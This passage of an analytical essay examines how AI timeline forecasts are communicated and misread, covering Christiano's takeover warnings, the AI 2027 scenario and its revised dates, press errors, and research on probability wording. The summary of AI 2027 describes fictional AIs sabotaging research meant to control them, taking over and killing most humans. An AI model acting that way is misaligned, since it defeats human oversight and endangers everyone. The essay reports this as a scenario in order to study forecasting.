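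Other outlets made him sound less connected to OpenAI than he was. Forbes Australia captioned his quotations "formerly of OpenAI". Newsweek called him only an "expert" in the headline of its report on the later lectures, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), though the article mentions the board.

His role also made people suspicious, for conflicting reasons. Wilkins thought that sitting on OpenAI's board undermined his warnings. Dellinger pointed out that some of the researchers raising the alarm work for nonprofits, which can use urgency to raise money. A commenter on Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* feared instead that the association would stop him from speaking honestly about AI companies. His November statements are some evidence against that worry.

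### The CNN interview

On CNN in late November, Anderson Cooper, who had interviewed Jacob Coxon in September, read Christiano two lines from his Toronto lecture, one about the most likely cause of death and one about a high risk of takeover within three years. Hopkins (2026), in *He Told Anderson Cooper the Weapon, the Motive, and the Victim*, reports that Christiano stood by both and was careful to say he spoke as a researcher and a citizen. By this account, Cooper kept the reference to the lecture hall when he read the first line, but Hopkins wrote in the subtitle that AI is the most likely thing to kill "you".

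Kokotajlo had used the same kind of opening to correct Patel, but Christiano did not use his to soften anything. This is good evidence that he meant the starkest sentence in the coverage, and that it was not a slip reporters had seized on. Hopkins is a partisan witness who wrote up the interview as an Agatha Christie mystery and wants readers to pressure politicians. He also paraphrases the crucial reply as "in effect: yes", so we can't tell from his account whether Christiano told CNN's viewers how much the odds depend on how fast companies build.

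## How revised forecasts are reported: the case of AI 2027

A revised forecast is harder to report than a new one, because the reporter has to describe two estimates correctly and check that they measure the same thing. The AI Futures Project has changed its dates repeatedly since it published AI 2027, first making them later and then much earlier. Its forecasters have complained about how newspapers covered the changes, and they are right about the worst articles. But they also put a year in their title and gave much less prominence to the figures that would have prevented the confusion.

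### What AI 2027 describes

Kokotajlo and colleagues published AI 2027 on 3 April 2025. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems can do almost all of its programming by early 2027. The systems then take over the company's research, each generation helps to build a better one, and within about a year OpenBrain has superintelligence. China steals one of the models, which makes the Americans less willing to slow down. When there are signs that the AI is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control, a committee of executives and officials votes on whether to carry on.

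The story has two endings. If the committee carries on, the AIs gradually gain control of almost everything, and in 2030 they kill nearly all humans with a bioweapon. If the committee slows down, the company makes its AI safe, with a good deal of luck. In August 2026, on episode 50 of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Lifland said the team had worried that a single ending would make them look more confident than they were.

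The introduction to AI 2027 describes its story as one of many possible futures. Kokotajlo and colleagues were also fairly modest about dates in the original PDF, writing that it was "strikingly plausible" that superintelligence could arrive by the end of the decade.

The year in the title came from Kokotajlo, whose median for AGI was 2027 when Lifland wrote the first draft in early 2024. Kokotajlo moved his median to 2028 in February 2025, and Lifland's was 2031 at publication, but the team did not change the story's dates. Replying to Randaly's *Comments on "AI 2027"* (2025), Lifland explained that changing them would have taken a lot of work and that 2027 seemed about as justifiable as 2028. It was roughly every author's modal year for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do a company's programming better, faster and more cheaply than its human programmers. Each author gave at least about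 a 20% chance of reaching that milestone by 2027, and Kokotajlo gave nearly 50%.

### How the dates moved

Kokotajlo's AGI forecasts had been getting earlier for years. AI Futures Project reconstructs a median of roughly 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. They got later in 2025 and earlier again in 2026, while the group's updates switched from one milestone to another:

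| Forecast made | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| January 2026 | Automated coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |

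All the dates are medians except in the last row, which assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. Kokotajlo's "2030" in January was his forecast for AGI, while his "2028" in April was for an automated coder. Someone who compared the two might conclude that his AGI forecast had moved two and a half years closer, but his AGI median had moved by only about a year and a half, to roughly mid-2029.

During 2025 the forecast dates moved later, mainly because AI was progressing more slowly than the scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the scenario's numbers with what had happened and estimated that progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that pace, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence, which happens within 2027 in the scenario, would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. They expected it to happen somewhat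 later than that, because growth in computing power and staff would probably slow.

Two months later, in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) moved their forecast dates earlier because AI had improved at coding faster than they expected. They relied on a measure called the time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an AI can complete at a given success rate. Kokotajlo now thought it was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He also cut his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because the model Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

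Cutting the target to a third removes about 1.6 doublings (log₂ 3), or a little over six months at the new rate. The group's model is more complicated than this calculation, so the real effect may differ. Still, a good part of the revision seems to have come from the group changing its mind about how capable an automated coder has to be, and readers would not learn that from a headline about faster progress.

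### What the newspapers got wrong

At the end of December 2025, AI Futures Project released a new forecasting model with its own website, which showed the results for Lifland's settings by default. In January, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had delayed his prediction and now gave 2034 as the date for superintelligence. The group replied with a list of errors in the coverage. It accused some outlets of implying that the authors had been confident of 2027, and others of comparing the old modal year with a different kind of figure, usually the result of a single run of the model on median inputs, or of treating the results for Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view.

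| Outlet | Implied confidence in 2027 | Compared unlike figures | Took Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | Accused | Accused | Accused |
| The Independent | | Accused | Accused |
| Inc | Accused | | |
| Daily Mirror | Accused | Accused | Accused |
| The Washington Post | | Accused | Accused |

Inc's article was less accurate than the group's list suggests. Sheridan (2026), in *AI Expert Predicted AI Would End Humanity in 2027*, began by saying that Kokotajlo "predicted the end of the world would happen in April 2027". In the scenario, OpenBrain's AIs are still taking over the company's programming around that time, and they don't kill people until 2030, in only one of the two endings. Sheridan also wrote that Kokotajlo now forecast superintelligence in 2034, mistaking Lifland's settings for Kokotajlo's view, but the group did not accuse Inc of this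 error. At the time, Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation was 2029, and he expected superintelligence about a year later, so his own date was probably around three years earlier than the one Inc gave.

The Guardian took more care. The Irish Examiner's syndicated copy of its article, *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*, reports that the authors described 2027 as a "most likely" guess and that some of them had longer timelines. It also quotes Kokotajlo as saying "our timelines were longer than 2027 when we published". The complaint that the Guardian implied confidence is therefore only partly fair, although these hedges come after an opening sentence about an expert who has "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". Saying that "some" authors had longer timelines is also an understatement, because all of their medians were later than 2027.

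The complaint about unlike figures is justified. The Guardian contrasted 2027 with the early 2030s for AI that can code autonomously, then gave 2034 for superintelligence. The reporter should have seen from Kokotajlo's quotation, further down the same article, that 2027 was the wrong starting point.

The Independent's *AI 'could be last technology humanity ever builds'* gave Kokotajlo's own prediction as "around 2030" and attributed 2034 to the group's model. Readers could tell the two apart, so the accusation that the newspaper passed off Lifland's settings as Kokotajlo's view looks wrong. But the article has errors that the group did not list. It presents Kokotajlo's post on X as an explanation of the December update, although the group's own record shows that he wrote the post in November.

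The Independent's headline is more misleading. The words "last technology humanity ever builds" came from Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, who said this could happen if people failed to make AI safe and that its likelihood remained "an open question". He also told the newspaper that he did *not* agree with the scenario's timeline, but the headline presents his warning as part of it, with the phrase "in 'doom timeline'".

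### How big was the delay?

Medians for the same milestone moved much less than the newspapers' dates suggest. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's AGI median moved from mid-2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years, and Lifland's moved by three and a half years. These figures follow the group's practice of assuming the middle of the year when it knows only the year of a past median. Subtracting the scenario's 2027 from the model's 2034 gives a seven-year delay for superintelligence, two to three times as long. The Independent printed those two dates but also reported "about a three-year delay", which is close to the right figure.

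The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later, and two and a half years is a large change in nine months. A fair article could have reported both facts and still criticized the group.

The retellings added their own mistakes. The Guardian reported that in one possible ending, the AIs kill all humans "by mid-2030". TechCentral.ie, whose report follows much the same order, gave the date as "by the mid-2030s", which is up to five years later. The subheading of eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* (2026) describes a "leading AI doomsayer" rethinking the timeline "for Humanity's End", but the group had revised its dates for AI abilities. Its new model does not forecast extinction. The Guardian and The Independent both reported this as though it were part of the revision, and Inc turned it into a statement that Kokotajlo "doesn't know if and when" AI will destroy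 humanity.

### How much of this was the authors' fault?

Randaly objected to the title AI 2027 within days of publication. The authors did not believe that 2027 was the median year, so by their own estimates "their warning will be falsified immediately before it is needed". If nothing dramatic had happened by the end of 2027, people might stop listening just as the danger became real. Lifland sympathised and accepted that perhaps they should have set the story later. He also asked why the scenario had seemed confident despite its many caveats, and Randaly agreed that "precise" would have been a better word than "confident".

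That distinction is helpful, but the title can still mislead. A detailed story has to happen in some year, and readers can understand that a novelist who sets a war in 2027 is not predicting one. But the website called AI 2027 a "research-backed AI scenario forecast", so readers could reasonably take the year as the forecast and the story as an illustration of it.

Kokotajlo has since written that the team held a survey to choose the name, and that his favourite was "What 2027 Looks Like". In hindsight he thinks only his third choice, "What Superintelligence Looks Like", would have been better than the title they used. Even that option came with a proposed web address containing "2027". A title without a year might have attracted fewer readers, which is a drawback for people trying to warn the public.

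The later median was available at launch to anyone who looked for it. Kokotajlo has pointed out that it was in the scenario's first footnote and that he posted about it online. He says he also explained both the later date and the difference between a median and a mode to Kevin Roose, a New York Times journalist who interviewed him. *Introducing AI 2027*, the launch post on co-author Scott Alexander's blog, Astral Codex Ten, was subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The number appeared openly in places where people who follow AI forecasting would find it, while everyone else saw the title.

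Kokotajlo sometimes left the hedge out when speaking. In his 2025 interview with Douthat, he said "We predict" that AI systems would become good enough in early 2027 to automate the job of software engineers. He was summarising the scenario, but a listener couldn't have known from that sentence that his own median was later.

Even people who discuss AI forecasts for fun misread the title of *AI 2027*. *My AI Predictions for 2027* argued at length against the scenario's dates and drew the reply that "we actually all agree" that timelines are longer than 2027. The forecast was poorly communicated if a critic could argue against it while agreeing with the forecasters.

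In November 2025 the authors added a note to the foreword of AI 2027 explaining that 2027 had been their modal year. The note was online about six weeks before the January articles, so reporters could have seen it. But it described the medians only as "somewhat longer" and didn't give the years in its text. To compare the same statistic in the old and new forecasts, a reporter needed either the old medians or the new modal year, and AI Futures Project admits that "we didn't report our new mode or old medians very prominently". It then published a detailed table of past forecasts and changed the model website to show Kokotajlo's settings first. These changes make the same mix-up less likely, though Lifland's dates now need to be labelled as his.

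The AI 2027 team has not been entirely consistent about the milestone either. In his reply to Randaly, Lifland gave 2027 as the modal year for a superhuman coder. The foreword note gives it as the modal year for AGI, a more demanding milestone for which Lifland's own median was a year later. On AXRP, Lifland said more loosely that 2027 was one of the team's most likely years, or close to the modal year, for the rapid progress that would follow the automation of nearly all human work. These statements may all be true, since neighbouring milestones can have the same modal year, but a reporter trying to state precisely what the team believed in April 2025 would get a slightly different answer from each.

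### The model behind the date

In mid-2025 titotal, who is a computational physicist, went through the code of the timelines model that accompanied the scenario. One of the objections concerned a curve to which the forecasters gave roughly a 40% chance of being right. On this curve, the time horizon first doubles in 4.5 months, and each later doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The doubling times form a series with a finite sum:

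4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

On this curve, the time horizon doubles infinitely many times within 45 months, so the curve predicts unlimited ability before the end of 2029, however weak AI was at the start. A Reddit user showed how odd this is by changing the starting time horizon from 15 minutes to 15 *nanoseconds*. Even then, the model's most likely date for a superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, although its median was 2035.

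The authors defend the title on the grounds that 2027 was their modal year, the single most likely one in their forecast. But if the model's forecast peaks in the next year or two even when AI can barely do anything, the peak is weak evidence that 2027 was especially likely. This problem affects the medians less, since they respond more to the starting point.

The authors' best reply to titotal's criticism is that the model did not produce the date. Lifland told AXRP that the timelines forecast mainly explained the team's reasoning, and that they did not simply copy its results into the story. On that account, flaws in the model don't undermine the date, but the date has less support than a visitor to a "research-backed" website would have assumed. Lifland also accepted some of the criticisms and changed the model. By July 2025 his median forecast for AGI had moved from 2031 to 2033, partly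 because of corrections to the model.

Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, thought titotal was holding the forecast to the standards of a physics model. He argued that people have to make decisions about AI even without a rigorous model, so rough probabilities with reasons attached are better than nothing. This is a good defence of publishing the forecast, but it doesn't address titotal's specific complaint about the curve. Mowshowitz also objected to how the economist Tyler Cowen had shared the critique, under the title "Modeling errors in AI doom circles", which made a review of one model sound like a judgment on a whole community.

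The group also found an error in a graph it had published with the forecast. In their February 2026 review, Lifland and Kokotajlo reported that coding time horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the original model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph. Anyone who checked the forecast against the graph would have thought it predicted growth about 50% too fast (1 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 1.5), although the model's central run was close to the observed pace.

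### "After All"

By November 2026 the forecasts had moved early enough that Lifland and colleagues titled a post "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". Their main new evidence was a report by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, which had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. METR estimated that the company's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, and guessed that by October 2026 AI itself was responsible for perhaps 80% of the extra speed. The group's figure of a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI comes roughly from adding 80% of the extra 0.9, or 0.72, to the original rate of 1.

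That was far more than the group had expected. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the model had put the chance of so large an acceleration by November below 4%. The acceleration was also about five months ahead of the scenario, meaning that AI was speeding up research as much as the scenario had projected it would five months later. This does not mean that AI as a whole was five months ahead, since the group's August review had found progress running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace.

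The new title is in one way more accurate than the old one. In 2025, the title's year was earlier than every author's median. Now all the authors think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, so a reader who takes the title's year as the group's median for that milestone will be right.

But the title leaves out the condition, even though the authors argue in the post that companies should pause or substantially slow down. "Looks like" is a weak hedge for evidence this uncertain. The group's simpler methods gave central dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and the authors warned that they had written the post quickly and might have made modelling mistakes. They also had no firm explanation for why their previous model had been so wrong.

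The strangest part is "After All", which suggests that the group predicted 2027, gave up on it and has now returned to it. That is close to the story the group had objected to in January. The group may have meant only that the year in its old title looks right again, but a newspaper could reasonably take the phrase as an admission that it had once expected 2027.

Some readers were already going further than the post did. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) worried that people were treating full superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher that year somewhat below 50%. He also complained that people giving timelines often meant different things, and listed six, from the development of a particular AI system to the death of everyone on Earth.

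Press coverage in November kept some of the hedges that the group had left out of its title. In *'I was seriously wrong'*, Croxton (2026) reported for Defense One that, according to experts, superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". "May" and "as soon as" mark next year as the early end of a range. This is a fair way to describe superintelligence in 2027, although readers could easily remember 2027 as the expected date.

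A Chinese report carried by 凤凰网 had a better headline than the original title, because it kept both the milestone and the uncertainty. It said roughly that a superhuman AI researcher may arrive next year. The article included the condition about a slowdown and warned that METR's figure of 80% for AI's share of the extra speed was a guess. It also gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for the 1.9-fold speedup, and reported that other assumptions about the difficulty of the tests gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. If AI did contribute 80% of the extra speed, the speedup due to AI could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 2.5 across that wider range.

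The summary under the headline still wrongly said that the forecast date for a superhuman AI researcher had moved five months earlier. The five-month figure compared the acceleration with the scenario. Kokotajlo had previously given an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, so his median was about the end of 2028. If he now thinks one will probably arrive in 2027, his date has moved at least a year earlier.

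## How listeners understand hedged forecasts

In November 2026 the AI Futures Project called a superhuman AI researcher "likely" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Even listeners who hear that exact wording, rather than a clip or headline, have to decide what probability "likely" means and how the "if" affects the date. For more than sixty years, researchers have studied how people interpret such phrases, but almost always in forecasts of wars, elections, weather or climate change, so applying their results to AI takes some guesswork.

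### How likely is "likely"?

In March 1951, American intelligence officials warned that an attack on Yugoslavia that year "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, a State Department official asked one of them, Sherman Kent, what odds they had in mind. In *Words of Estimative Probability*, Kent recalls answering about 65%, which jolted the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much lower odds. Kent then asked the colleagues who had approved the wording, and their answers ran from 20% to 80%. No attack came in 1951, but their interpretations differed so much that nobody could say whether the estimate had been wrong.

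Kent wanted analysts to tie their words to numbers, so that "probable" would mean about 75% and "almost certain" about 93%. He also wanted them to use "possible" only for events whose odds they could not estimate, and never to strengthen it with an adjective like "serious". Some colleagues, whom Kent called the "poets", resisted. One accused him of trying to give language a "bogus precision".

Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey in which 240 intelligence analysts and 63 policy officers put numbers on words like these. Analysts largely agreed on "likely", with 83% answering within ten points of the most common figure, 70%. For "serious possibility", only 49% came that close to the most common figure, and answers ranged from about 25% to 95%. "Expect", the verb Patel used when he wrote that Kokotajlo "expects superintelligence next year", also failed Wark's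 test for agreement, since only 64% of analysts answered within ten points of the most common figure, 80%.

Members of the public also interpret "likely" sensibly on average. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 volunteers, over half of them Australian, eight sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what chance the writers had meant. On average, the volunteers took "likely" to mean 73%, within the 55–80% range that the American agencies prescribe. But when readers saw only words, without numbers, 41% of their best guesses for "likely", "unlikely", "very likely" and "very unlikely" fell outside the official ranges. Guesses also varied more for "unlikely" than for "likely".

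On Patel's podcast, Kokotajlo called the full automation of AI research "slightly more likely than not in 2027". A listener who takes "likely" to mean 73% will understand the AI Futures Project's phrase as a higher probability than that.

The meaning of a word like "likely" also depends on the subject. In a Scottish study, *End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*, 10 of 19 professional forecasters meant 50% or less when they called an avalanche "likely", and the lowest figure any of them gave was 8 slopes in 100. Some of them may consider even a 10% chance of an avalanche high. The meaning of "high risk" varies just as much. According to Teigen's 2022 research review, *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, one health authority recommended the term for any medical risk above 1%, while students and even doctors thought it meant around 40–50%. Anyone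 who understood Christiano's "high risk" of an AI takeover as those doctors did would have heard a figure close to his full-speed estimate of 50%, and about three times his overall estimate from September.

Two phrases with the same numerical meaning can lead people to opposite decisions. Teigen describes an experiment about Marianne, a patient considering a new migraine treatment. Nearly all participants advised her to try it when they read that there was "some possibility" it would help, but only a third did when they read that this was "quite uncertain". Both phrases suggest a chance of about 30–35%. Two forecasters who give AGI a one-in-three chance by 2030 could therefore leave very different impressions if one calls it possible and the other calls it uncertain.

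People can take a probability word as stronger when they hear several experts use it. Teigen reports that when two financial analysts call a profit "rather likely", people conclude that it is "quite likely". This makes sense if the analysts reached their views separately, but less so if the experts share a model, as the AI Futures Project's forecasters do, or if a listener has heard the same guest on three podcasts.

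### What "could" does to a date

The way people use "could" can mislead, even though it looks like a safer hedge than "likely". In *Can > Will*, Teigen and Filkuková (2013) compared predictions of what *can* happen with predictions of what *will* happen. In an example from Teigen's review, a test of 100 batteries shows that they last between 1.5 and 3.5 hours. People say that a battery *will* last 1.5 hours but *can* last 3.5, even if only 5–10% of the batteries last that long. Speakers thus use "can" for extreme outcomes, yet people believe that these outcomes are probable.

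Similar experiments have covered other words. People's choice of outcome for a word often doesn't match the probability they give when someone asks them to turn the same word into a number:

| Word | Outcome people choose for it | Commonest probability among Wark's analysts |
|---|---|---|
| Will | The lowest in the range | 100% |
| Likely | One near the middle | 70% |
| Could | The highest in the range | 50% |
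| Unlikely | One outside the range | 20% |

The mismatch for "could" is a serious problem for timeline forecasts. In August, Lifland gave a 10% chance of an automated coder by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030. "An automated coder could arrive by June 2027" accurately describes that forecast, but a listener who takes "could" to mean about 50% will put Lifland's median about two and a half years too early. "AGI could arrive by 2027" misleads in the same way when the speaker means the early end of a range of dates and the listener assumes a chance of about 50%.

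The experiments were about quantities such as battery life, where the striking extreme is the largest number. For arrival dates, the striking extreme is usually the earliest date, and the experiments can't show whether people use "could" for it in the same way. Headline writers seem to use hedges this way. Defense One's "may arrive as soon as next year" gives the early end of the forecast, though "as soon as" at least makes that clear.

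Calling the most probable year "likely" can make it sound much more probable than it is. People call the middle value "likely" even though it may have far less than an even chance of being exactly right. The invented forecaster from the first section might naturally call 2027 "the likely year" based on a 25% chance, and a listener could easily take that to mean 70%.

Listeners can take "unlikely" to mean that a forecast rules something out. In *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*, participants saw a graph of projected sea-level rise and chose an amount that was "unlikely". Most chose an amount outside the range of the climate models. Someone who hears that AGI is "unlikely" before 2030 may similarly conclude that no serious forecast allows for it. Kent had tried to prevent this misunderstanding by explaining that if analysts wrote that Castro was unlikely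 to try to shoot down an American U-2 spy plane, they meant there was around a 25% chance that he would.

### Chances given as numbers

Replacing the words with numbers removes much of this vagueness, but people can still disagree about what a number refers to. For *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked 750 people in New York, Amsterdam, Berlin, Milan and Athens what that forecast means. To meteorologists, it means that rain falls on three out of ten days with conditions like these. About two-thirds of the New Yorkers chose this answer, but only a fifth to a third of people in each European city did. The Europeans most often answered that it would rain for 30% of the time. Several people in New York and Berlin thought the forecast meant that three out of ten meteorologists believed it would rain.

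Listeners can easily mistake the probability in an AI forecast for the share of experts who expect the event, because so many of these forecasts come from surveys of experts. The Forecasting Research Institute made the reverse mistake possible when it asked its panelists for a share of votes and reported the answers as a probability. A listener might also take "a 30% chance of AGI by 2030" to mean that AI will be able to do 30% of human work by then.

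Gigerenzer and colleagues blame forecasts that don't say what the percentage is a percentage of. They describe a psychiatrist who used to tell patients that Prozac gave them a 30–50% chance of a sexual problem. He meant that three to five patients in every ten would have one, but many patients thought that something would go wrong in 30–50% of their sexual encounters. He could clear this up by saying that the percentage referred to patients, and a meteorologist can say that it refers to days. AI forecasters have no such group, since AGI can arrive for the first time only once. A 30% forecast for AGI is a degree of belief, and the best available way to check it is to see how often the forecaster's other 30% forecasts come true.

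Misreading the rain forecast made little difference to what people said they would do. Those who understood it as meteorologists do said they would take an umbrella when the chance of rain reached 56%, on average. The threshold was 54% for those who thought a 30% chance meant rain for 30% of the time, and 51% for those who thought it meant rain over 30% of the region. Similarly, a listener who thinks a 30% chance of AGI means that 30% of experts expect it will probably still treat AGI as a real but smallish possibility.

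Listeners can make a more serious mistake with an election forecast, because it may be given as a share of the vote or as a chance of winning, and the two numbers can be far apart. Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020), in *Projecting Confidence*, showed 4,151 Americans a projection for an invented Senate race in which an expected 55% of the vote was equivalent to an 87% chance of winning. People who saw the 55% expected the candidate to get 56.5% of the vote. People who saw the 87% expected 64.6%, which would be a landslide, and were more certain who would win. Of the people who saw only a chance of winning, nearly 9% gave almost the same number as their estimate of the vote share.

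When researchers asked how likely a candidate was to win, people who had just read that the chance was 87% answered 70% on average. Part of the gap comes from people confusing the chance of winning with the vote share, as 38% of all participants gave the same figure for both. Others may have distrusted election forecasts after 2016, when many forecasters had put Hillary Clinton's chances above 90%. If listeners also pull AI probabilities towards 50%, they will take a 90% forecast to be weaker than it is and a 10% risk of AI takeover to be larger.

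A second experiment suggests that people may act as though an outcome is more settled than they say it is. Westwood and colleagues had 1,171 people play a game in which voting cost a dollar and improved their team's chance of winning more money. People voted less often the further that chance was from 50%, with voting down about 3.4 percentage points at 70% or 30%. Changes in the projected vote share had no detectable effect.

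AI forecasts also mix chances with quantities. Amodei's "90%" was a share of code, but a listener who caught only "AI", "90%" and "six months" could take it for a probability. A 50% chance that AI will be able to replace programmers could become a forecast that AI will replace half of them. The election experiment is only a rough guide to how often this happens, because voters are used to reading about vote shares, and AI has no equally familiar number for listeners to confuse with a probability.

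### "By 2030" and "5 to 20 years"

There seems to be no published experiment, even from 2025 or 2026, that asked people what they thought "50% by 2030" meant in an AI forecast. The nearest study asked people to make forecasts, not interpret them. In May 2024, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues asked 825 American adults and 582 AI researchers when an AI would exist that could feel and perceive the world (*Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, 2025). Some gave probabilities for fixed dates, and others gave dates for fixed probabilities. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, these two forms of the question had produced forecasts of 34 and 17 years until human-level AI, but Dreksler and colleagues found no significant difference between them.

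Their results show how a question about dates can hide the possibility of "never". The median member of the public saw a 25% chance that AI would never have subjective experience. Yet the members of the public who had to name a year by which it was 90% likely, with no option to answer "never", gave a median of 2075. Someone who believes there is a 25% chance of "never" can't consistently name such a year, because they think the chance of it ever happening is only 75%. These are medians of different answers, so they may not describe any one person.

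A forecast given as a range of dates can also leave out the possibility that the event never happens, as "AGI will arrive in 5 to 20 years" does. *When, not if* (Ballard and Lewandowsky, 2015) compared two ways of presenting climate projections. One gave a range of outcomes for a fixed year, such as warming of 1.6 to 2.4°C by 2065. The other gave a fixed outcome with a range of arrival dates, such as warming of at least 2°C between 2054 and 2083. People were more certain about the outcome in the second version. Two later attempts to replicate the effect failed, so it may be small or not exist.

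Listeners may also forget the word "by". Someone who remembers the invented forecaster's median as "about 50%, 2029" could easily take it as a prediction for 2029 alone, to which the forecaster gave only a 12% chance, and worry less about 2027.

According to Teigen, people often seem to think that every value in a range is equally likely. Someone who hears "5 to 20 years" this way will put the median at 12.5 years, which can be badly wrong if the forecast is lopsided. Lifland's August forecast gave an 80% chance that an automated coder would arrive between June 2027 and October 2070. The midpoint of that range is early 2049, 19 years after Lifland's median. Kokotajlo's range ran only from January 2027 to April 2030, so the same mistake would put the median off by about ten months.

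Listeners may also think that Kokotajlo knows more, because people tend to treat a narrow range as a sign of knowledge. They do this less for subjects they consider unpredictable, and AI may be one of them. Listeners also can't tell from the range alone how confident the forecaster is. Software developers asked to estimate how long tasks would take gave equally wide ranges whether they were supposed to be 50%, 75% or 90% sure. A forecaster who says "5 to 20 years" could therefore be 50% sure or nearly certain, and may not have decided which.

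Phrases without numbers are even vaguer. In Wark's survey, 34% of respondents took "the next few years" to mean two to five years, 30% two to four, and 19% two to three. So when Patel changed Erdil's "next three years" to "the next few years", some listeners may have taken it to mean as long as five years.

"At least" may distort a forecast less than its literal meaning suggests. Teigen points out that a speaker with a much larger number in mind would normally have given it, so listeners expect a value near the stated minimum. Readers who saw Fortune's claim that AGI was "at least a decade away" may therefore have inferred a date not much later than Karpathy's "about a decade".

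### Whether the "if" registers

There is less evidence on how listeners understand conditions, and most of it is indirect. Wark's survey included a few sentences from real intelligence reports, with the names changed. In one, an economy would "probably continue" on its course, barring some event. Respondents most often read this as an 80% chance, the same as for "probably will" on its own. In another, a president "might" be willing to act if something continued. Respondents most often read this as 50%, the same as for "might" alone.

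The condition evidently did not make the analysts lower their numbers. They may have sensibly assumed that it held, or they may have ignored it, and the survey can't show which. The difference matters to anyone planning around a date, since a listener who forgets the invented forecaster's no-slowdown condition will plan around a 52% chance by the end of 2029 instead of 39%. Wark did not test what people remembered afterwards, which is what matters most for a podcast heard on the way to work.

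Other experiments suggest that people overlook hedges even when they are shown them. Westwood and colleagues showed some people a forecast of only the vote share, and gave half of them a margin of error as well. The margin had no effect on their estimates or on how certain they were. A condition such as "if the companies don't slow down" may be easier to take in than a margin of error, since people can picture it. When Wintle and colleagues put the official meanings of probability words in a linked table, only 47% of the readers who had the link opened it. People are probably no more likely to read a forecaster's footnote, and Kokotajlo had put his later median in the first footnote of AI 2027.

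### After the date passes

People usually say a forecaster was right if the outcome falls inside the forecast range or exactly on its boundary. They are much less likely to say so if it falls just outside, so a forecaster who wants to look right can give a wider range. According to Teigen, the confidence attached to the range makes no difference. Kokotajlo's August range covered 80% of the probability, so he saw a one-in-five chance that the automated coder would arrive outside it. If it arrives in May 2030, many people will still say he was wrong.

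People also tend to read a single probability as a yes or a no. Westwood and colleagues suggest that people take an 85% chance of victory as a prediction of victory, which may help explain why so many people accused forecasters of getting the 2016 election wrong. The AI Futures Project will face the same reaction if 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher.

Such a miss should count against a forecaster, but how much depends on the number. Suppose one forecaster gives a milestone a 70% chance of arriving in 2027 and a sceptic gives it 10%. If it doesn't arrive, the first forecaster had given that result a 30% chance and the sceptic 90%, so

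0.90 ÷ 0.30 = 3

and someone who trusted them equally at the start should now trust the sceptic three times as much. If the first forecaster had said 25%, the ratio would be only 1.2, and the miss would tell us very little. A listener who remembers both forecasts as "2027" will treat the two misses as equally bad.

The same reasoning applies when an event happens early. Sarma and colleagues report that in a 2025 survey, a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics, by 2040. Another quarter gave it only 30%. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. This favours the first group's forecast over the second's by a ratio of 2.7. It doesn't refute the second forecast, because things with a 30% chance happen quite often, but people who heard "30%" as "no"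 will think it does.

A forecaster's phrasing can also affect how much blame they get. Someone who says "I am 70% sure" appears to take more responsibility than someone who says "there is a 70% chance". Teigen notes that listeners may trust the first speaker more but could also blame that speaker more for a mistake. More generally, confidence helps advisers only until people can see how accurate they are, and then it backfires. People can check a weather forecast the next day, but checking an AI timeline can take years, and by then the forecaster has often published new dates.

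## What timeline messages do to public opinion

In an experiment published in The Journal of Politics as *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested how Americans react to different dates for AI's arrival. Reading that AI might take people's jobs made participants more worried about unemployment, but whether the AI was supposed to arrive in 2026 or 2060 made little difference.

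### One warning with three dates

In March 2024, Menon and Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI" in 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group, and that it could replace people in jobs such as software engineer, legal clerk, teacher and nurse. The control group saw no date.

Participants then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's jobs. They also rated how worried they were about losing work and how much they supported policies such as limits on automation, money for retraining and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone).

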